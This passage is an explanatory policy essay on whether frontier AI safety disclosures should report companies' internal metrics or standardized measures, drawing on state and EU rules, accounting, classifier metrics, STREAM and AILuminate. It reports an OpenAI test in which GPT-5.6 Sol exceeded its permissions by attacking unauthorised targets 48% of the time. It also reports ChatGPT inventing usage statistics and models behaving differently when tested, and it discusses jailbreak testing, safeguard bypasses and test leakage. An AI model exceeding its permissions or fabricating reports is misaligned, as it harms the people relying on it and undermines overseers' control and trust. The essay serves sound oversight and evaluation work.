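# Should Frontier AI Safety Disclosures Report Companies' Internal Metrics or Standardized Measures?

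## What do AI companies report about safety now, and what are the two options?

In frontier AI safety disclosures, the companies that build the most capable AI models describe what could go wrong with those models and what protections are in place. Leading developers began publishing these disclosures voluntarily, and California, New York and the European Union have since written such reporting into law or into codes that support the law. Companies still largely choose which tests to run, which figures to publish and how to define each figure, so it is hard for outsiders to judge whether a model's protections are getting stronger or weaker. One remedy is to make companies publish the figures their own managers use, and another is to make them all publish the same measures.

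### Developers, deployed models and safeguards

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. If the company and its affiliates also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a large frontier developer and has most of the duties under the law. Deploying a model means making it available to third parties to use, modify, copy or combine with other software, but giving outside testers access does not count. A deployed model is therefore one that customers can use, either in a chat app or through an interface on which other businesses build products.

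A safeguard is anything that stops or catches harmful use or behaviour of a deployed model. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen. The developer has probably trained the model to refuse. A classifier, a separate and usually smaller model, may also check the question or the answer and block it. If both fail, staff who review patterns of use may later notice the account and close it. A company can weaken one of these layers while strengthening another, so a figure for the classifier alone would not show how overall protection had changed.

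### System cards and risk reports

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model. It describes the tests the developer ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it put in place. Some tests measure what the model can do, such as whether it could help someone carry out a cyberattack. Others examine how the model behaves or how well the safeguards work.

The figures in a system card depend on choices that a casual reader will not notice. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) gives an example from OpenAI's card for its model GPT-6 Astra. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, the model sometimes refused a task, which left unclear whether it could have succeeded. OpenAI counted refusals as successes. This errs towards overstating the danger, which is defensible, and the card discloses it. But a competitor that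 counted refusals as failures would report a lower score for an identical model. OpenAI also disclosed in the card that one safeguard, monitoring the model's reasoning, had become harder and less reliable. It released the model anyway, relying mainly on the model's underlying alignment.

Developers publish risk reports at regular intervals rather than with each model release. A risk report assesses the risks of all a developer's models, including unreleased ones it uses only in-house. This regular schedule would make risk reports a good place to track figures over time. A system card describes a model only at launch, and safeguards can change the week after.

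### What the three regimes require

Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) describes SB 53 as the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. New York followed with the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. In the European Union, the AI Act sets the binding duties, and the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how companies can show they meet them. Signing the Code is voluntary, but most of the relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

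| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, Code of Practice (safety chapter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | AI Act duties apply since August 2025; Commission can enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| What the public gets | Safety framework; a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model | The same | Summaries of the framework and of each Model Report, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
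| What only the authorities get | Summaries of risks from in-house use, by default every three months; incident reports | The same | Full framework and Model Report; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide annual turnover, under the AI Act |

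None of the three texts fixes a metric for safeguards, or a method for measuring them.

California's SB 53 does not standardize safety reports, although the Legislature declared in the law's opening findings that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was required. The operative sections require a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including its own danger thresholds, and to publish summaries of the assessments it made under its own framework. A system card that contains these summaries is enough. The Act encourages developers to match industry best practice in their reports but does not require it. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The Act also orders a yearly review by the state's Department of Technology, but the review deals only with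 which models and companies the law should cover.

The Act allows penalties against a large developer that breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about its management of catastrophic risk, but not against one that picks an easy test. It also leaves a gap that makes safeguards harder to track over time. A company must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified model, and its own framework defines what counts as substantial. Because a classifier is separate software, on a plain reading a company could loosen the classifier around a year-old model without publishing a new report. If the change also materially modified its framework, the company would have to publish and justify that modification within 30 days.

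New York's Act repeats most of this almost word for word, including the hopeful finding about standardized disclosure. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed an earlier version in December 2025 while objecting that it lacked "adequate specificity", then signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that brought it into line with California's law. One difference is that New York's Act creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services that can write rules and may consider further reporting or publication requirements if it decides they would help safety and transparency. The Act's examples of such requirements are modest (information after an incident, plans for sharing information, copies of frameworks), and none is a measure of safeguards. Still, the clause could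 allow the office to require a common measure without a new statute.

Illinois also has a frontier AI law (American Enterprise Institute, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026). It is unclear how long the state laws will last. A House draft would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and a Senate draft would also displace them (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

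The EU Code requires much more detail. Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must normally give a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for these models. The report must contain all results of tests relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, and explain how the company ran and scored each test and how hard it tried to draw out the model's full abilities. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company must describe every safety mitigation and its limitations. To the extent that its case for releasing the model depends on those mitigations, it must also test how well they work, including under deliberate attack. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions, and include a log of what changed and why.

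The European Commission's Code still leaves the choice of measure to each company. Test methods must be "at least state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, so the required methods change as research advances. A risk estimate may be a probability or just a word such as "moderate". Tiers of rising risk must be measurable, but each company defines its own. The Code lists eight kinds of safeguard as examples, so two companies may have different safeguards to measure. The closest it comes to a controlled comparison is an exemption that lets a company skip some duties for a model that scores no higher on relevant benchmarks than an earlier model already judged safe. But the Code does not name the benchmarks, and the scores measure what the model can do. Safeguards are considered only as a known difference between the two models.

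Martino Lena objects that a provider can satisfy the Code while disclosing little, because the provider decides what is relevant. The objection holds for what the public can compare, since published summaries need only "high-level descriptions" of the results and the safeguards. It seems too harsh about what the AI Office can obtain, because the Office can request information and access to a model. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler, 2026) dates the Office's first formal requests to 24 August 2026.

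### The two options

An internal management metric is a figure that a company already produces and uses to run its own systems, under its own definition. One example is the share of traffic that a company's classifier flags. The classifier scores each exchange between a user and the model, and the system flags the exchange if the score passes a threshold. The company tracks the flagged share from week to week. Its staff have chosen the categories of harm, the threshold and the products that count as traffic. The technology publisher Tim O'Reilly has proposed a rule that would make AI companies publish such figures as their managers see them.

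A standardized measure has the same definition and method for every company, set by someone outside the company. One example is the success rate of a fixed set of attacks. An outside body writes, say, 1,000 prompts designed to trick a model into giving dangerous help. It also decides how many tries each prompt gets, which safeguards must be switched on, and which answers count as a success for the attacker. Every company's model is then tested on the same prompts. If 40 succeed against one model and 90 against another, the rates are 4% and 9%, and the gap reflects the products and their safeguards, within the limits of sampling error.

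The two options differ in who defines the figure. In the example, one figure comes from real traffic and the other from a test, but either kind could fit either option. If a company runs its own private set of attacks every week and uses the result to make decisions, that result is an internal metric. A regulator could in principle define "flagged share" identically for every company, which would make it a standardized measure drawn from real use. An internal metric must also be one that managers use. Current law allows a company to report a score that it defines itself and computes only to print in a system card, which fits neither option because managers don't use it.

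People who call for "standardized reporting" may want a standard test, which every company runs the same way, or a standard format, which lets each company choose its own test but requires it to report the same details: the number of tries, the safeguards in place and the scoring method. STREAM, a reporting standard that researchers proposed in 2025, is a format. So are the Model Report's rules on how to describe a test and Martino Lena's proposed public list of the points in a model's life at which developers make judgement calls. Suppose two companies each report a 5% success rate for attackers, but one allowed a single try per prompt and the other allowed a hundred. A standard format would reveal that difference, but readers would need a standard test to learn how the two companies compare under the same rules.

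### Why accounting is a useful comparison

Financial reporting has used both kinds of rule for decades. US companies prepare their accounts under generally accepted accounting principles, or GAAP. A private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes most of these rules, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, enforces them for publicly traded companies. The most important aim here is comparability, which means that a difference between two companies' figures, or between two years' figures, should reflect a difference in what was measured. Companies also publish profit figures of their own design, but they generally have to include a reconciliation, a table that shows each step from the company's figure to the GAAP one. For example, a firm with a GAAP profit of $90 million might report an "adjusted" profit of $120 million, with a table showing that it left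 out $20 million of restructuring costs and $10 million of pay in shares.

Accounting resembles AI safety reporting in the ways that matter for disclosure rules. In both, insiders know far more than readers, gain from looking good, and often have real reasons to think a uniform measure fits their business badly. Accounting also has a long record, which AI does not yet have, of thousands of companies reporting under both kinds of rules. Sometimes the rules changed, so researchers could compare the periods before and after.

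The comparison with financial reporting is weakest on units, because safety measures have no common unit. The reconciliation above works because every line is in dollars. A flagged share of 0.2% and an attack success rate of 4% are fractions of different totals, so a company can't get from one to the other by adding or subtracting. It also can't add its record on biological weapons to its record on cyberattacks to get a total, as it can with the sales of two divisions.

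Errors in safety figures may be harder to discover than errors in financial accounts. A company that overstates its profits eventually runs short of cash, but a company whose classifier misses misuse may never learn what got through. Developers also have a stronger reason to keep safety information secret than most financial information, because people trying to defeat safeguards read what companies publish. Both state laws allow redactions for public safety and cybersecurity. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, a problem that auditors don't face when they count stock. Evidence from accounting is therefore most useful for understanding how companies behave when they may define their own figures, and much less useful for judging whether a good common measure of safety can exist.

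## What is the case for reporting the metrics managers use?

Medieval merchants devised their accounts voluntarily, to track their own trading ventures. In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, O'Reilly (2023) argued that AI regulation should begin with what developers already measure, because accounting rules grew out of records that businesses already found useful.

Developers were collecting large amounts of data on how people used their models, attacking the models to find weaknesses, and adding layers of protection, but regulators could see very little of this work. O'Reilly wanted regular reports on "the metrics that they themselves use to manage and improve their services" and to prevent misuse. He feared that without this detail from the people who run the systems, regulators would come up with ideas that sounded plausible but didn't work.

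O'Reilly saw internal metrics as a starting point for common standards, not a substitute for them. In the same essay he wrote that regulating companies would be impossible if each reported its finances in its own way. He asked for an AI equivalent of GAAP, with a standards body to oversee it, an agency to enforce it and auditors to check the reports. Under his plan, companies would publish the metrics they use and agree with their peers on a common set, and regulators would then make the best practices compulsory. This depends on companies' metrics becoming more alike over time.

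### The turn to telemetry

In 2024 O'Reilly and the economist Ilan Strauss founded the AI Disclosures Project at the Social Science Research Council in New York. It planned to learn which metrics companies use to run their AI systems, and then build disclosure standards from the best practice it found. It made little progress towards a common language in its first year because the technology was so new, the project wrote in a foreword to O'Reilly's *One Year Later* (2025). It kept the goal, but it had realized that companies already had much of what it wanted as telemetry, the records and measurements that software produces automatically as it runs.

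*OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), published in the project's newsletter, Asimov's Addendum, divides telemetry into three kinds. A log records single events, such as which content filter fired, what kind of violation it detected and what the system did next. A trace follows one request through every stage, such as the two web searches behind a single answer. A metric is a number calculated over many events, such as an error rate or the average cost of a request.

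The newsletter's writer also ran a small experiment that shows why an auditor would want the logs as well as the metrics. The writer asked ChatGPT for statistics on their own use of it, then calculated the same figures from their exported conversations. ChatGPT had reported 24 active days in the month, but the export showed 29, and most of the other figures differed too. ChatGPT probably had no access to the usage data and made up at least some of its precise-looking numbers.

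The project has also changed its view of who should see the figures. In 2023 O'Reilly wanted companies to report to regulators and the public. In August 2025, the AI Disclosures Project's *Year One* proposed that governments use telemetry as a basis for confidential third-party audits. The newsletter had already suggested that a company could meet the EU Code's monitoring duty by giving the authorities access to part of its telemetry through a secure connection. Some confidential sharing already happens. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, some non-public results of its internal monitoring, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. Confidential sharing keeps useful details away from attackers, but the public has to rely on what the auditor is free to publish.

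### Do the reasons hold up?

The case for reporting the metrics managers use is that they already exist, they describe real use, companies can publish them often, and a company that falsified them would mislead its own managers.

Companies already have the metrics their managers use, so reporting them should take less work than running a new set of tests. According to the system card for its model GPT-5.6, for example, OpenAI tested the model on hard cases with the system-level safeguards switched off and continues to monitor the same categories of harm after launch. It should therefore have figures from actual use to report alongside the test scores.

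But a company can only report what it has recorded. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. For eleven months, Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on the platforms where outside contractors chat with its models and rate the answers. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms. Requiring Anthropic to publish the figures its managers used would not have exposed the gap, because they had no figure for it.

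The second reason is that internal metrics can describe what happens to real users, while a test describes what happens with selected prompts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives both kinds of figure for the same update to GPT-5. In the table, a failure is an answer that did not fully meet OpenAI's own guidelines. The drops in test failures are calculated from the scores. In the first row, failures fell from 73% to 8%, a relative drop of 89%.

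| Subject of conversation | Test answers that met the guidelines, before and after | Fall in failures on the test | Estimated fall in failures in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar emergencies | 27%, then 92% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 77%, then 91% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50%, then 97% | 94% | About 80% |

Someone who saw only the test scores would have overestimated the improvement in two of the three areas. This is a good argument for publishing live figures as well as test scores. It is not a flaw in the tests, which OpenAI filled with cases its models were likely to get wrong.

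The live figures are also hard to interpret. OpenAI published the size of each fall but not the failure rate itself, so a 65% fall could mean a drop from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. The events are also extremely rare, with OpenAI estimating that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of all other messages. In a million messages, it would flag 90 of the 100 real cases and about 1,000 harmless ones. If engineers then halved the false flags, the number of flagged messages would fall from about 1,090 to 590, even though users had not changed. OpenAI warned that its later measurements "may not be directly comparable to past ones" as its tools evolve.

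Telemetry can be reported frequently because logs accumulate all the time. O'Reilly wanted disclosures to be more frequent than the quarterly and annual reports used in finance. Anthropic's first two risk reports came out six months apart, in February and August 2026. If a company loosened a classifier in March, a monthly figure might reveal it in April. A later paper from the project, *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), gives frequency less weight than relevance and depth. It proposes that listed companies report important AI incidents within four business days, as they do cyberattacks. That makes sense for investors, who mainly need to hear about large events. But a safeguard can also weaken gradually without any incident, and only a regular series of figures would show that. Monthly figures would also give attackers faster feedback, which is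 a reason to delay some figures or send them only to an auditor.

The last reason, as the story of the merchants suggests, is that managers have an incentive to keep the figures they use accurate. A merchant who falsified the only set of books would soon make bad decisions, and a safety team that inflated its own detection rate would stop looking for the attacks it was missing. Published figures would therefore be fairly trustworthy, even without an outside check, if AI companies published the same figures they used for decisions. But a company can keep one figure for decisions and another for publication. For example, managers might follow the detection rate on every product while the company publishes only the rate for its best-protected one.

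A company can also publish two versions of a figure without meaning to deceive anyone. Anthropic's post *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reported that a new classifier system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. The technical paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), gives the same 0.05% as a "flag rate" in shadow deployment, which normally means that a classifier runs on real traffic without affecting the answers. A flag rate counts every flagged exchange, including the harmful ones, and no queries are refused in a shadow deployment. The post's wording doesn't make Anthropic look better, since the rate of false alarms can hardly be higher than the rate of all alarms. But someone who read only the post would misunderstand what Anthropic had counted.

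The law gives companies some reason to keep their figures consistent. Pao, Brien and Quinn (2026), in *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, warned companies that they risk lawsuits and regulatory action if their AI compliance records diverge from what they tell investors, customers and the public. That risk would deter companies from lying more than from choosing a favourable definition, because two figures with different definitions can both be true. Someone would therefore have to check that the published figure is the one in the papers managers use. The management approach in accounting similarly ties what a company reports about its parts to what its top decision maker sees.

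### What a report on safeguards could contain

Companies have already published several of the figures such a report would need, but they usually publish them one at a time, without the other figure that would most help readers interpret each one.

**Coverage** is the share of use to which a safeguard is applied. Anthropic published a coverage figure after the fact when it disclosed that contractors had generated about 133 million exchanges without the classifiers. To calculate coverage regularly, a company needs to count all traffic independently of the safeguard's own logs. Those logs omit unprotected exchanges, so using them for the total would make coverage appear to be 100%.

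**Recall** is the share of harmful attempts that a safeguard catches where it is applied. A company could estimate it by drawing a random sample of traffic, having careful reviewers pick out the harmful attempts, and counting how many the safeguard had caught. If reviewers found 200 harmful attempts and the safeguard had caught 180, recall would be 90%. This is difficult when harmful attempts are rare, because the sample must be large. If one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, reviewers would need to go through about two million to find 200.

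A second AI model can do most of that reading. After Anthropic discovered its coverage gap, it had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from authorised attempts to break the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 of the authorised attempts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Regular checks like this could produce a recall figure for ordinary traffic, although the figure would be too high if the second model missed the same attacks as the safeguard.

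OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations explains why its detectors must accept some false flags to achieve useful recall, but it gives no recall rate.

**Time to detect and fix** combines two figures, and a second incident at Anthropic shows why a company should publish both. A few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key that let them use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, according to The Next Web. But the route had been open for several weeks by then, and Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip. Reporting only the time to fix would have made the incident look well handled by leaving out the slow detection.

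**False alarms** are the best documented of the four. Besides the 0.05% figure, Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5, which it launched with almost all biology questions diverted to a less capable model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that a retrained classifier cut these diversions by about 85% in testing. It gives no matching figure for the harmful requests that the new classifier misses, saying only that Anthropic verified that the classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. The classifier may therefore have become better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones, more permissive overall, or both.

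Successful appeals against account bans are another signal of false alarms. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 successful appeals for the first half of 2026. In the previous half-year, Anthropic received 52,000 appeals and overturned 1,700 bans. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to about 11%. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, or its reviewers may have become better at recognising mistakes, and the published figures fit either explanation.

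Anthropic changed units within the same series. For late 2025 it counted 5,005 "pieces of content" reported to NCMEC, the US clearing house for child abuse material, and for early 2026 it counted 15,079 "reports". One report might cover several pieces of content, so these figures do not show that reporting tripled.

### What if managers mostly watch engagement and cost?

False alarms are the best documented, probably because they annoy paying customers, which gives a company commercial reasons to track them even if it cares little about safety. Missed attacks rarely produce a complaint. A rule requiring companies to publish the metrics their managers use might therefore reveal a lot about growth, speed and cost, but very little about whether safeguards work.

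Published examples show developers weighing safety against these other goals. Anthropic reported how much computing its new classifiers use alongside their refusal rate. The first generation added 23.7% to the computing needed to run a model, and the new one adds about 1%. When OpenAI tested "safety summaries", a feature meant to help ChatGPT recognise risks that emerge only over time, it also checked whether users preferred the answers they got without it, and found no meaningful preference. Both checks are sensible, since a safeguard that uses too much computing or annoys users may not last. By contrast, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 legal filings about AI that US-listed companies had made to announce significant events, and found that they dealt almost exclusively with commercial ventures.

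Supporters of the proposal can reply that a lopsided set of metrics would itself be informative. The AI Disclosures Project began partly from the worry that companies may identify a risk correctly but spend too little on countering it. Its newsletter also argued that telemetry reveals a company's business model. For example, an AI company that tracks the length of conversations may eventually design its product to prolong them, especially if it earns money from sponsored content. By the same reasoning, a regulator would learn something important about how a company is run if disclosures showed that its managers receive a weekly figure for time spent in the app but none for missed attacks.

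This reply is persuasive only if companies must disclose everything on the dashboard, or at least state which safeguard figures they don't track. If they can select a few metrics that look relevant to safety, readers won't notice what is missing. Even when a company discloses that it has no recall figure, readers can't tell whether recall went up or down. The rule could also discourage measurement, because a company that expects an embarrassing result can avoid publishing it by never calculating it.

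Outsiders could get around this if they could ask questions that managers had not asked. Anthropic has tried a version of this. Researchers write their own questions about a sample of real conversations, such as whether the model pushed back on the user. Claude answers the questions for each conversation, and the researchers receive only totals and descriptions of groups of similar answers. Teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR each used about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, according to Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*. To protect privacy, the system drops any group with too few conversations or accounts. Serious misuse is rare enough that it could easily be among the dropped groups.

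## What is the case for standardized measures, and how do they fail?

A standardized measure requires a company to calculate a figure even if it would prefer not to know the result.

### Why a fixed method helps

The same model can get very different scores on the same test, depending on the software that connects it to the test. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it announced a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzles. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had used its own software, which let the model reuse its earlier work. With the test's default software, the model scored 62.7%. Both figures are accurate, and OpenAI's set-up may be closer to how customers use the model. But anyone who compared the 99.9% with a competitor's score from the default software would be comparing the software as well as the models.

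Companies that choose their own methods can pick ones that make their models look better. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) gives examples from tests of general ability. Some companies tried several versions of a model to find one that suited a particular benchmark, and others compared their models with competitors' outdated scores. Companies can also have good reasons to change a method. OpenAI rewrote a multiple-choice biology benchmark as open questions for o3, to make it harder and more realistic. The new version was probably a better test, but readers could no longer compare the result with multiple-choice scores.

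A fixed method is just as useful for tracking one company over time. SecureBio, which studies biological risks, has a benchmark of requests that a model should refuse. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes running these requests on early versions of OpenAI's models with the blocking classifiers switched off, so that only the model's own refusal training could prevent an answer. Earlier models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused under these conditions, but an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely did. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request.

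Every variant refused the requests throughout the assessment when all of OpenAI's production safeguards were on. A test of the complete product would therefore have shown no change, even though one layer of protection had almost disappeared. A standardized measure of safeguards needs to specify which layers are active, and would be more informative if testers ran it on single layers as well as the whole product.

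### What STREAM requires a report to state

McCaslin and colleagues wrote STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its first version covers benchmarks that measure whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

Suppose a company reports that its model answered 60% of the questions on a laboratory troubleshooting test correctly. Under STREAM, the report would also have to cover six subjects:

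1. The threat. The report explains which danger the test bears on and what score, if any, would show that the model has or lacks the worrying ability. It includes a sample question with the model's response.
2. The test and its scoring. The report gives the number and type of questions and explains how the testers wrote and checked the grading criteria. If people graded the answers, it describes them and how often they agreed. If another model did the grading, it names that model and states whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models.
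3. The set-up. The report identifies the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the techniques the testers used to draw out its full ability.
4. The results. Besides a typical or best score, the report gives the uncertainty, the number of runs and the results under other conditions.
5. The comparison. The report describes how people did on the test, who they were and how the testers recruited them. If there was no human comparison, it explains why and offers another.
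6. The conclusion. The company states how dangerous it thinks the model is, what evidence would prove it wrong and how it expects near-future models to perform. It also reports any notable disagreements and how long it allowed for interpreting the results before release.

Readers could understand the 60% much better with these details. They could tell, for example, whether refusals had lowered the score. The time allowed for interpreting results also matters. SecureBio delivered its final report on GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November 2026, four days before OpenAI released the model.

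Some of this information could help attackers. STREAM proposes that companies leave sensitive details out of the public report, show them to an independent body such as a government AI safety institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

STREAM is of limited use for judging safeguards because it covers what models can do. Its requirement to list the active safeguards would apply directly to a safeguard test, and McCaslin and colleagues expect the standard to be fairly easy to extend to other kinds of risk. But STREAM standardizes only the format, so two companies could follow it perfectly and still report results from different tests.

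### How much published results leave out

Companies and researchers already run many of the same benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gathers published results from leaderboards, testing software and contributors, matches up the different names for the same model or benchmark, and marks missing information. The researchers applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results.

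Almost none of the results included enough information for someone else to repeat the test. The researchers checked for only a few settings, mainly maximum answer length and "temperature", which controls how random a model's word choices are. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule. They also found 180 cases in which a developer and an outsider had reported on the same model and benchmark. In these cases, outsiders gave 16.6% of the settings on average, while developers gave none.

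The benchmarks had little documentation. The researchers checked for 28 items, such as what a benchmark measures and what its known limits are, and the median benchmark documented 10.7% of them.

Results were also rarely checked. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. When different organisations had published scores for the same model on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases (52%).

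These figures probably overstate the problem somewhat. A setting would count as missing if a developer gave it in an appendix but it was never entered in the database. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can easily produce a gap that large on a small benchmark. And the concern applies mostly to tests of ability. Only 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks came from developers alone, compared with 15.1% on benchmarks in which the model acts as an agent. Even so, the disagreements mean that requiring every company to report its score on a named benchmark would not produce comparable figures unless the rule also fixed the settings.

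Evaluation Cards are easy to confuse with EvalCards, a reporting format that Ruchira Dhar and colleagues proposed earlier. Reuel and colleagues classify both EvalCards and STREAM as partial reporting frameworks without a database of results.

### AILuminate, a common safety test

AILuminate is close to a standardized measure of safety. MLCommons, a non-profit that makes benchmarks for the AI industry, designed it to measure how often a chatbot gives a harmful answer to a hazardous request. The paper *AILuminate* lists twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, child sexual exploitation, indiscriminate weapons, suicide and self-harm, privacy, defamation, and specialized advice in areas such as health and law.

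MLCommons publishes half of the about 24,000 prompts in each language so that developers can practise, and keeps the other half private for the official test. Several AI models, tuned to work together, check whether each answer violates a written standard. The chatbot's grade depends mainly on how its number of violations compares with that of a reference system, which MLCommons based on the safest small models that anyone can download.

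The table shows how the grades would work if the reference system gave 240 violating answers to 12,000 private prompts, or 2%.

| Grade | Rule | Violating answers in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of answers | Fewer than 12 |
| Very Good | Less than half as many as the reference | 12 to 119 |
| Good | Between half and 1.5 times as many | 120 to 360 |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many | 361 to 720 |
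| Poor | More than 3 times as many | More than 720 |

These grades could help a business choose a chatbot, but they are too coarse to track safeguards. In the example, a chatbot whose violations rose from 130 to 350 would stay at Good. And if MLCommons switched to a safer reference system with 100 violations, a chatbot that also had 100 would drop from Very Good to Good without having changed. It would be much better to publish the underlying percentage over time.

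AILuminate also leaves out some safeguards and some kinds of use. Each test is one prompt and one answer, so it can't detect protections that fail over a long conversation. Sending thousands of hazardous prompts would normally trigger a provider's abuse detection, so MLCommons (2026) has providers agree to let its prompts through. MLCommons could hardly run the test otherwise, but the results don't show whether the provider would have caught and banned a real user who sent the same prompts.

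Several leading models have received grades of Good or Very Good, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). MLCommons has published results in English and French and is working on other languages. It also has a separate test of how well chatbots resist jailbreaks, which are deliberate attempts to get around a model's safeguards. MLCommons tested 39 models, and none did as well under attack as on the ordinary test. The jailbreak test is more useful for judging safeguards against determined attackers, but it is still a draft (version 0.5). For now, MLCommons concentrates on models that anyone can download and withholds their names, so outsiders can't yet use the test to compare the leading companies.

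### Saturation

A test is saturated when models score too high for it to distinguish between them. This now happens within months. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. The company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 78.5% on ExploitBench. The 99.9% score on ARC-AGI-3 came about six months after that test's release.

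Those tests measure ability, whereas a safety test is usually saturated when failures have fallen to zero. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked something other than the authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra never did. The test was therefore saturated when OpenAI first published results from it, so it can't show whether a later model is better than GPT-6 Astra.

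A model that scores zero failures on a test may also fail more often than the score suggests. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. With a true rate of 1% and 300 trials, that chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 trials can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but can't distinguish a rate of 0.5% from one of 0.005%. Over a million uses, that is the difference between about 5,000 failures and about 50.

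Saturation matters less when the aim is to detect weakening safeguards. A test that every model passes can still show a decline, as SecureBio's benchmark did when GPT-6.2 Astra stopped refusing, though it can't show an improvement. Such a test is worth keeping as long as it is difficult enough that a model with weakened safeguards would fail it.

### Leaked test items

If a model's training data include the test, its score partly reflects memory. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of hazardous prompts it has never seen. A test has 1,000 prompts, and 400 of them have leaked into the training data along with suitable refusals. If the model refuses all 400 and fails on about 60 of the other 600, its published failure rate will be 6%, even though it will still give harmful answers to about 10% of the new hazardous prompts that customers send.

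Test material can leak into training data without any intention to cheat. MLCommons notes that many benchmarks are public, and that even companies with policies against training on them struggle to keep them out of such huge datasets. A description of a test can be enough to cause concern. When Anthropic's researchers studied a test of how models behave in fictional ethical dilemmas, they chose models whose initial training had finished before Anthropic first wrote about the test in public, so they could be sure the models didn't know the scenario.

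BenchRisk, an independent method for judging the quality of benchmarks, scores their longevity, meaning how well they will hold up against leakage, saturation and gaming. According to MLCommons, the median score among 26 AI benchmarks was 5 out of 100, while AILuminate scored 75 because of its private prompts and its reserves. MLCommons has an obvious interest in publicising that comparison, and the scores measure the risk that a benchmark will go stale, not how far leakage has raised any company's results.

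### Training to the test

Developers can also train a model on material that resembles a test without using the test itself. Whether this is a problem depends on how far the improvement extends beyond the test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Teaching Claude Why*, using older versions of Anthropic's model Claude.

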